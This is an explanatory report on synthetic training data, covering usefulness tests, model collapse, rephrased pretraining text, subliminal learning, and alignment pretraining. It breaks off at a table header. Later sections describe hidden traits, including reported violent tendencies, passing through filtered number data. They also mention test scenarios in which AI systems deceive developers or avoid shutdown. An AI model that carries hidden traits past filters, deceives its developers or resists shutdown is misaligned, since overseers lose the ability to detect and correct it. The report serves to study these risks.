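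The bound also implies that other data can stop being useful. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a total divergence of 0.715, the bound is lowest with real data alone once there are about 3,130 real examples, even if the supply of other data is infinite. More data reduces random error but not the bias from training on the wrong distribution. The threshold comes from minimising an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself, so it is only a rough guide. In experiments on classifying clothing reviews as positive or negative, with reviews of books, DVDs and other products as the extra data, the best α did rise with the number of clothing reviews, and more distant products led to more errors.

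A developer's real data may come from somewhere other than where the model will be used, such as a different hospital. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) finds that giving synthetic data more influence can help in this case if they approximate the target better than the real data do. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) identifies covariance, which describes how features vary together, as a statistic worth matching. Its theory ignores interactions between classes, but selecting generated images to match the covariance of real ones improved the accuracy of deep networks, for both GAN and diffusion images.

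### Testing one dataset on few real cases

These theorems depend on quantities that a developer mostly can't measure. She can instead train one model with the synthetic data and one without, then compare them on real test cases. But those cases may require expert labels or trials on a physical robot. Tao, Xu and colleagues address this problem in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (August 2026).

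For each real test case, let δ be the loss of the model trained on real data alone minus the loss of the model trained on both real and synthetic data. A positive δ means the synthetic data helped on that case. The synthetic dataset is useful if the average of δ over P is above zero, so the natural hypothesis to test is that this average is zero or less. But when a few cases have very large differences, evidence against this hypothesis builds up slowly. Tao and colleagues therefore test a narrower hypothesis, that δ is symmetric around zero, so that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size.

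Under this hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Suppose five test cases give differences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, with an average of 0.18. There are 32 ways to assign signs to these five numbers, and three of them give an average at least that high. If the hypothesis were true, a result this good would occur about 9% of the time.

With hundreds of cases there are too many combinations of signs to list, so the procedure samples them and bets on the results. It starts with a wealth of 1. In each round it assigns random signs to the differences and wins if the new average is lower than the observed one. Tao and colleagues set the payoffs so that wealth doesn't grow on average if δ is symmetric. With their settings, nineteen wins in a row raise the wealth to just over 10, while a loss in the first round cuts it to about 0.07.

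If wealth reaches 10, the procedure classifies the synthetic data as useful. If a batch of test cases cuts wealth to half or less, the procedure draws a larger batch of new real cases and continues with the remaining wealth. It also moves to a new batch when further wins would add little, and it stops when the real cases run out. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying one's wealth by ten is at most one in ten, so if δ is symmetric, the chance of a false positive is at most 10%. This bound holds even if the developer checks the result continually and stops when she likes, whereas an ordinary t-test loses its guarantee if she keeps adding cases until the result is significant.

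Tao and colleagues compared the procedure with a betting test of the average itself. The table shows the share of useful datasets that each test found and, in brackets, the average number of real cases it used.

| Task | Sign-flip procedure | Test of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class problem with five features | 61% (1,024) | Just over 50% (more than 1,000) |
| Scheduling data packets in a network | 78% (88) | 72% (144) |
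| Predicting radio signal maps, squared error | 51% (227) | 3% (up to 400) |
| The same maps, overlap of areas with strong signal | 93% (40) | 96% (40) |

False alarms stayed below 10% in every task. The sign-flip procedure had a large advantage on squared error, but none on overlap, where no single map can produce an extreme loss. The "real" cases all came from a program or a detailed simulator, so the procedure's performance on recorded data is unknown.

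The radio maps are also evidence about fidelity. Tao and colleagues made 196 synthetic datasets with a simulator that traced far fewer rays and reflections than the one used for the reference maps. All were cruder than the reference, but 123 still lowered the squared error. Only 93 improved the overlap, so whether a dataset was useful depended on the measure, even with the maps and training method fixed.

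The procedure's main weakness is that synthetic data can make δ asymmetric without being useful. Suppose the data lower the loss by 0.1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 but raise it by 110 in the remaining one, so that the average loss rises. A first batch of 200 real cases has an 82% chance of containing no bad case, and the procedure would then almost certainly declare the data useful. The formal guarantee still holds, because it covers only a symmetric δ. Tao and colleagues exclude such examples by assuming that synthetic data can't make the model worse on average, which they consider approximately true when the synthetic distribution is close enough to the real one. The test therefore relies on some of the fidelity that a developer might hope to do without. Testing the average directly avoids this assumption but requires a known limit on the loss and usually more real cases.

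The real cases must also be drawn from P in both tests. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that adds the output of a pretrained generator to its small dataset and finds that its model improves in cross-validation on its own records. If those records under-represent the patients the model will serve, the improvement is not evidence that the synthetic data will help those patients.

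## Models trained on the output of earlier models

A hospital or a robotics team usually generates a synthetic dataset once, trains a model on it, and tests the model on real cases. But generated text and images end up on the web, where developers collect training data for the next generator. Over many rounds, a difference between the synthetic and real distributions that was harmless in the first round can grow until the models' output loses much of its variety and accuracy. Researchers call this model collapse.

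### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

Suppose a quantity has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer draws 100 samples and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. She then draws 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, discards the old ones, fits again, and repeats.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate tends to be too small. For n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, a standard result that *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) recovers as a special case. With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to 90% of its original value after ten generations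 and 37% after a hundred.

Checking a single generation would not reveal a 1% bias in the variance, because chance alone typically puts an estimate from 100 samples off by about 14%.

Most runs end with less variance than the average. Variance changes by multiplication, so a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%, and a few runs with high variance pull the average up. The median variance after 100 generations is about 0.13. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median still falls to about 0.36. The mean also drifts, and with maximum likelihood it typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from 0.

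### Why rare cases vanish first

The next table shows what happens to common and rare values when the variance falls to 0.37 and the mean stays at 0.

| Distance from the mean, in original standard deviations | Real distribution | After the variance falls to 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 68% | 90% |
| More than 2 | 1 in 22 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| More than 3 | 1 in 370 | About 1 in 1.4 million |

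Values near the middle become more common, while the most extreme ones almost disappear. A model that failed on every value beyond 3 would lose at most 0.27 percentage points of average accuracy, since only 1 real case in 370 lies there. But it would get every one of those cases wrong, so its reliability would suffer much more than its average accuracy.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process for data in separate categories. A category with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for a category with a probability of 10%. Once a category is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't return. If the process runs long enough, only one category survives. Each category's chance of being the survivor equals its original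 probability, so the 1% category has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events are often the ones that matter to marginalised groups.

### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original. They tested for collapse by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model predicted the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, continued this way to the ninth generation, and ran the whole series five times.

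Perplexity on real test text is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that actually come next. Fine-tuning on real text lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the real text, performance declined only slightly. However, the models that received real text trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not explain the whole difference.

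Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the models worse, so repetition wasn't the underlying cause. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The models were therefore losing rare real text and adding rare errors of their own.

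Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may have sped this up. Beam search follows several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it favours common text even if the model itself is accurate.

### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

In both the normal example and the series without real text, each generation's data replace the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead, with generated text added to the older human text.

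The comparison of the two schemes uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d features. The first model trains on T real examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Each later model trains on T new labels that the previous model generates, with fresh noise added. Under replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n generations the expected squared error is nσ²d/(T − d − 1).

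When data accumulates across generations, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the fitted model only 1/i as far as it would alone, and so adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total squared error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

With ten features, 111 examples per batch and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. The table gives the hundredth model's error.

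| Training data for the hundredth model | Error |
|---|---|
| 111 examples from the previous model | 10 |
| 11,100 examples from the previous model | 0.52 |
| 111 real examples and 99 generated batches | 0.16 |
| 11,100 real examples | 0.0009 |

The second row shows that a larger training set helps but doesn't stop the error from growing. In the third row, the error stays bounded although only 1% of the data are real. Accumulation also limits the loss of variance in a normal distribution. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if the developer keeps all earlier samples, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n, where n is the initial number of real samples. With 100 real samples, this bound is 98%, even if every later sample is generated.

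Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The table shows each model's loss on held-out stories, where lower is better.

| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
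| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

The improvement under accumulation doesn't show that the generated stories contained new information, because those models also trained for more steps. The harm from replacement is clearer, since the small GPT-2's loss still rose to 2.18 when Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let the generated set grow as large as the accumulated one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic and counted as real only because the researchers tested on them.

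The second row shows how much the sampling method matters. Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a generator favour its most probable outputs more strongly. For a normal distribution, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 0.9 each round, so ten rounds leave about 35% of the original. Larger samples don't reduce this shrinkage, though they almost eliminate the shrinkage caused by finite sampling. With 10,000 samples per generation instead of 100, finite sampling takes about 10,000 generations to reduce the expected variance to 37% of the original.

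Accumulation lost some of the variation in the image experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of VAEs on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially one face. Under accumulation, the error rose much more slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The last model could still reproduce glasses from a real photograph, so it could represent them even though it rarely generated them in new faces. For a series of diffusion models that generate molecular structures, accumulation kept the error roughly constant.

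### When a small generated share stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, conclude that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They too prove this for linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. When there are many more examples than features, the squared error on real data is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

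where n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² is the average squared difference between the correct label and the one the synthetic data would give. More data shrink the first term but not the second. The next table uses 100 features, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which makes the synthetic labels very poor.

| Total examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
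| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A 1% share of synthetic data makes almost no difference with 10,000 examples. With a million, it doubles the error, and adding more data beyond that point soon stops helping. The claim is therefore correct within the model, but the lowest error a developer can reach with a 1% share is still very small.

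The result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that the model can't tell which examples are synthetic, and that the synthetic labels follow the same wrong rule however many there are. Real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, so the whole effect comes from incorrect labels. If c is zero, the second term vanishes. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that deviate from the real distribution as synthetic, so careless human labelling could have the same effect. They consider giving the synthetic examples less weight, but as the dataset grows, the best weight in their model approaches zero.

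Experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues partly support their theory. Small networks trained on handwritten digits stopped improving when another network had supplied some of the labels, with added noise. For a GPT-2 model trained on children's stories, even a moderate share of generated stories slowed the improvement from more data. The researchers expected this improvement to level off eventually.

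The two theories are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues emphasise that the error stays bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that it stops falling. In the regression example, accumulation keeps the hundredth model's error at 0.16, but the same amount of real data would have lowered it to 0.0009.

### Selecting outputs with a verifier

If wrong labels cause the damage, removing them should help. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a verifier decides which generated examples to keep. Suppose a generator mislabels a share p of its examples in a two-class problem, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct ones and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept data if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, or equivalently if p is below

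p\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Suppose a generator labels 1,000 examples and gets 700 wrong. A verifier that keeps every correct label and 30% of the wrong ones leaves 300 correct and 210 wrong. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a model trained on the kept examples is perfectly accurate when the generator's error rate, p, is below a threshold, p\*, and always wrong when it is above. In this example p\* is about 0.77, compared with 0.5 without a verifier. With limited data the change is less abrupt.

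One experiment used a network that computes the eigenvalues of small matrices, a problem whose answers a program can check. After the network trained on 200,000 examples, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. The generated data therefore contained many good answers that the network couldn't identify.

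New networks trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the original, despite having 50 times as much data. Selecting the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Networks trained on answers selected by an imperfect verifier still beat the original, even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. A fine-tuned Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, was hardly better than chance at choosing which of Llama 2's summaries to train on. Llama 2's own choices worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original. The best selection method kept the eighth of the generated summaries that were closest to the human ones. Training on these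 gave better results than training on all the human summaries.

In each case, information about P came from outside the generator. The eigenvalue verifier used the correct answers, and the best news verifier used human summaries. Even when Llama 2 selected the outputs itself, it was summarising real articles that it hadn't been trained on.

Verification can remove wrong answers, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. If it attempts 1,000 of each and a perfect verifier keeps only the correct answers, the kept set has 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from a half to a tenth. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse. A developer can avoid this shift by choosing the proportions of the kept set, but she needs to know what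 they should be.

### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some concern error on real data and differ in whether it must merely rise, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern changes in the distribution, such as vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases or the appearance of invented ones. Another defines collapse as additional data becoming less valuable than real data would be.

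Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of face generators on accumulating data, and the FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the images had become worse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the models had avoided collapse, since the error stopped growing.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise Shumailov and colleagues for moving between definitions. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when each generation fits a normal distribution with unbiased estimates, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 while the expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts, although readers could easily assume that the lost variance causes it. The expected distance is also misleading about individual runs, because it depends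 on rare runs in which the variance grows very large. In a typical run, the variance shrinks and the mean soon almost stops moving. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that results that hold with probability 1 are more informative than results about the average over many runs.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that the field still has no general definition of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses its own definition, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the accumulated regression model with an error of 0.16 has collapsed, although its error is bounded.

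### New real data and deployed models

Developers of deployed models don't normally discard their old data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, and they consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because they assume that new data replaces the old. They still see the loss of rare cases as a real threat. Turgeman and Tirer observe that generative models have continued to improve dramatically while developers still use uncurated web data. This is evidence against a rapid general collapse, but not against slower damage, which better methods, more computing power and deliberate data selection could hide. Developers also add generated text on purpose, such as rephrased web pages and textbook-style lessons, which makes the effect of accidental contamination harder to isolate.

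An odd habit in a model's output is weak evidence of model collapse, because fine-tuning on human preferences can also narrow the output, without any repeated training on generated data. For example, around April 2026, ChatGPT began to mention goblins so often that users noticed, and some commentators called this a symptom of model collapse.

Web data also include new human text, which the accumulation experiments left out. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for a normal distribution, any fixed share of new real samples in each batch eventually brings the estimates to the true values, even if the developer can't tell real samples from generated ones. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With batches of equal size, it can fall as 1/log t over generations t, but not as 1/√t. The estimated mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch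 is generated, and more slowly the further the generated share rises above half.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, says that current evidence suggests small, fixed proportions of human data are insufficient, and argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the generated distribution stays stable when 90% of each round's data are new and real. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which training on mixed data had effects ranging from significant harm to benefit. Some of these differences probably arise because some developers keep old data and others don't, and because some models make errors that more samples can't remove. A diffusion model may distort the distribution in the same direction every round, whereas the normal distribution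 in Turgeman and Tirer's proof always has the right shape.

Large training sets protect rare subjects less than common ones. A language model may train on trillions of tokens but only a hundred documents about an obscure disease, so the example with 100 samples may be more realistic for that subject. Comparing each model only with its predecessor wouldn't reveal the problem. In that example, each such comparison shows an expected variance loss of 1%, while comparing the hundredth model with real samples kept from the start shows a loss of 63%.

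## Generated text in the training of language models

In the collapse experiments, each generator imitated the text it had trained on. Developers who generate pretraining text on purpose usually want text that differs from the web, much of which is repetitive, badly organised or meant to sell something. They generate this text on a large scale; *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites one dataset for which researchers rephrased two trillion tokens of web text.

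### Rephrased pages and invented textbooks

A language model can generate training text in two main ways. It can rephrase an existing web page, keeping the information but changing the style, or it can write new textbook-style material on a given topic. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, did both with the same generator, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

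Pages were rephrased either as encyclopaedia articles or as lists of questions and answers. One source page advertises a cooling part for a Porsche, repeats the product's name three times and lists every model year from 1978 to 1989. The encyclopaedic version gives the same facts in three tidy paragraphs. The question-and-answer version contains mistakes. For example, it asks where the bolts go, because the generator treated "bolts" as a noun in the phrase "bolts in stock location", which means that the part fits where the factory part was.

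For the textbooks, the generator first outlined a ten-chapter book from a web page on the same subject. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. The prompts named one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts, to add variety. Any fact that isn't in the outline has to come from the generator's training, and the outline may itself be wrong. One outline, for a book about a baseball team's spring training, lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two training fields.

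A rephrased page keeps the content of a real document but changes its style, while a generated textbook chapter keeps little more than the topic.

### How much rephrased text helps

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. They trained the models on web text, generated text or mixtures of the two, and compared their loss on real text from books, scientific papers, court opinions, film subtitles and other sources.

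| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster with large data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web | Higher loss |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

A speed-up of this size doesn't require a large difference in loss. The researchers fitted the loss with the formula B/D^β + E, where D is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that more data can't remove. If β is 0.25, a mixture that cuts B/D^β by a third lowers the loss as much as training on about five times as much data would, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

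In a finer search with about 400 models, the best share of encyclopaedic text was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale. These shares are approximate, because the search tested 20% and 50% but no shares in between.

Kang and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in the training and test texts. By this measure, the web text was closer to the test texts than any of the generated text was, and it also contained the widest range of tokens. A mixture that included rephrased pages nevertheless trained better models, so resemblance to the test texts didn't determine which training set was best. However, token counts are a crude measure because they don't reflect how sentences and arguments are built, and rephrased pages might be closer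 to books and scientific papers in those respects.

The comparison also used unfiltered web text, so some of the speed-up may come from removing junk, which a developer could do by filtering the pages instead. The advantage of generated text seemed smaller for larger models, though the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

These results limit how far the theory of model collapse applies to a single round of training. Dohmatob and colleagues' theory predicts that even a small share of synthetic data eventually stops a model from improving. Kang and colleagues saw no such effect from rephrased pages at the scales they tested, but they consider their results for textbook-style text largely consistent with the prediction. Rephrasing is probably safer than writing from an outline, because the predicted harm comes from wrong labels and rephrasing ties the text to a real document.

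### Comparison with filtered web pages

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, used a stronger baseline. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on twelve benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM, the best collection of filtered web text, scored 13.77. For the generated text, a small model rewrote educational web pages in one of four formats. The researchers trained on the rewritten text alone or on an equal mix of rewritten text and original educational pages.

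| Format | Generated text only | Half generated, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Every mixture beat DCLM, but only the mathematics problems beat it without any web text. The original pages scored 11.82 by themselves, so the gain didn't come from choosing better pages. Rewriting also made poor pages useful. When the researchers replaced half of the educational pages with rewritten low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Cosmopedia, an existing collection of textbook-style text, scored 10.33 by itself, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that textbooks alone train worse models.

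The two studies disagree about the best share of generated text. Niklaus and colleagues found the highest scores at 60% to 80%, roughly double the earlier estimate. They measured benchmark scores instead of loss, which probably matters because a page rewritten as a table with a question and answer underneath looks less like the web but more like a benchmark question. This resemblance gives tables no advantage when the measure is loss on ordinary prose. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.72 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training data with data that match the format of the benchmarks.

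Adding web pages back restored much of the lost common sense, and Niklaus and colleagues argue that rephrasing can't replace the variety of natural language. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) suggests that rephrasing can at least contribute to common sense. In its tests on 400-million-parameter models, removing the rephrased text lowered performance on HellaSwag by 4.0%, while removing text in new formats harmed world knowledge most.

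Variety also seemed to matter more than polish. A Qwen 3 model asked to write mathematics problems with solutions followed the format every time. A SmolLM2 model gave complete solutions in only 68% of a sample of 1,000, yet its text trained better models. In the same sample, 115 of Qwen's texts began with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Variety may not explain SmolLM2's whole lead, because its training had also included rewriting, and Niklaus and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.29) between uniform formatting and scores across the generators they checked. An incomplete solution also differs from a wrong label on a photograph because the model still learns from the sentences that are there.

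### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Inspecting generated text for errors and lack of variety can miss another kind of problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection with the trait. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
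2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

In a Live Science report, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, Hughes (2026) writes that the student in Cloud and colleagues' experiment chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Hughes also reports that violent tendencies passed from teacher to student through data that contained no reference to violence.

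A list such as "654, 823, 571" is a plausible continuation of another list of numbers. It has no wrong label, and a human reader would find nothing about owls in it. The earlier theorem about gaps in training data helps explain why a student trained on such lists can still behave incorrectly on questions about animals, which lie outside the support of the number data. In subliminal learning, the student's behaviour in such a gap can follow the teacher's.

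### Why the student needs a similar starting point

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but mostly not when the base models differed. Their theoretical explanation is that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in a direction aligned with the teacher (as summarised by Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*).

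A model with two weights shows how a student can acquire some of a teacher's preference for owls by training only on numbers. The model's output for number prompts is the sum of its weights, and its score for "owl" is the first weight alone. The teacher and student both start with each weight at 1. Making the teacher prefer owls raises its first weight to 1.2, which also raises its number output from 2 to 2.2. The student then learns to output 2.2 for number prompts. The two weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each of them to 1.1. The student's owl score therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, half the teacher's increase.

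More generally, let v be the weight change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let g be the direction in weight space that raises the number output fastest. If v is small, the student's first training step is proportional to (g·v)g. The step's dot product with v is proportional to (g·v)², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

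The argument fails if the student has different weights. Suppose another model's owl score is 2 minus the first weight. The same training on numbers would lower that score from 1 to 0.9. The argument also covers only small steps and the teacher's overall change, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

Tang and colleagues tested the condition on small language models that differed in specific ways. They trained many students with varied settings and counted those that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

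| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

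Hidden traits of this kind can therefore transfer between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually small. Transfer through rephrased web pages should be weak in the studies by Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues, because they trained their models from random weights that the generators didn't share. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model.

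### Where the signal is

Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They counted the first number in each of the biased teacher's 10,000 answers, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those counts. The new sequences had no meaningful order, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models. In four OLMo models, the figure was 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers had made related changes to the data and found that most of the transfer disappeared in models trained to follow instructions.

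In the Pythia models, then, the preference is largely a property of the whole dataset and can't be detected in any single sequence. A developer with access to the unbiased base model could look for it by comparing number frequencies. But finding no difference wouldn't prove the data safe, because in other models the signal seems to depend on order or context.

Researchers disagree about the rest of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction, added to its internal features, that approximates the teacher's instruction. Others attribute the transfer to rare positions in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that varied random inputs produced much more transfer than structured data. If that holds widely, the variety that makes synthetic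 data useful for training can also make it better at carrying unwanted traits.

### Replications and limits

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning appears in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and for some animals but not others. It also depended heavily on context. A Qwen student trained with the model's default system prompt, a short text telling it that it is Qwen, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was absent. The normal rate was 8.9%.

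Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA fine-tuning. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and the most transfer at intermediate ranks (the rank is the inner dimension of LoRA's thin matrices). Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

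A low rank is a form of regularisation, which limits how freely training can change the model. Developers often regularise to prevent unwanted side effects, but here it strengthened one, the transfer of a preference. With high-rank adapters, penalising large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did adding new number sequences, but repeating the old sequences didn't. Training all the weights also transferred the preference, but it took far more sequences than training a low-rank adapter. Tang and colleagues also transferred a preference while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't necessary for the transfer.

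Ordinary prose can carry hidden preferences too. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. Rules and a language model then removed answers that showed any sign of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, even when they came from a different model family. Follow-up work found subtle traces in the text that people and language models could often identify, so this transfer seems to depend at least partly on meaning. The filtering therefore failed to remove detectable traces, and a better filter could in principle help. It would not help with the number sequences, which contain no such traces.

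Developers can also miss the trait when they test the trained student. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's preferred animal in answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a short story. The wolf example suggests that developers could also miss the trait by testing with the wrong system prompt. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where each student became the next teacher, the trait declined slowly in chains where the first student had acquired it.

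### Stories about how an AI behaves

Developers can also openly use invented text to shape a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether a language model comes to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power.

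One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text and another on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations acting as their developers intended in one set and against those intentions in the other. Both sets included news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

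For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions from published material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and no documents were written for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

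| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
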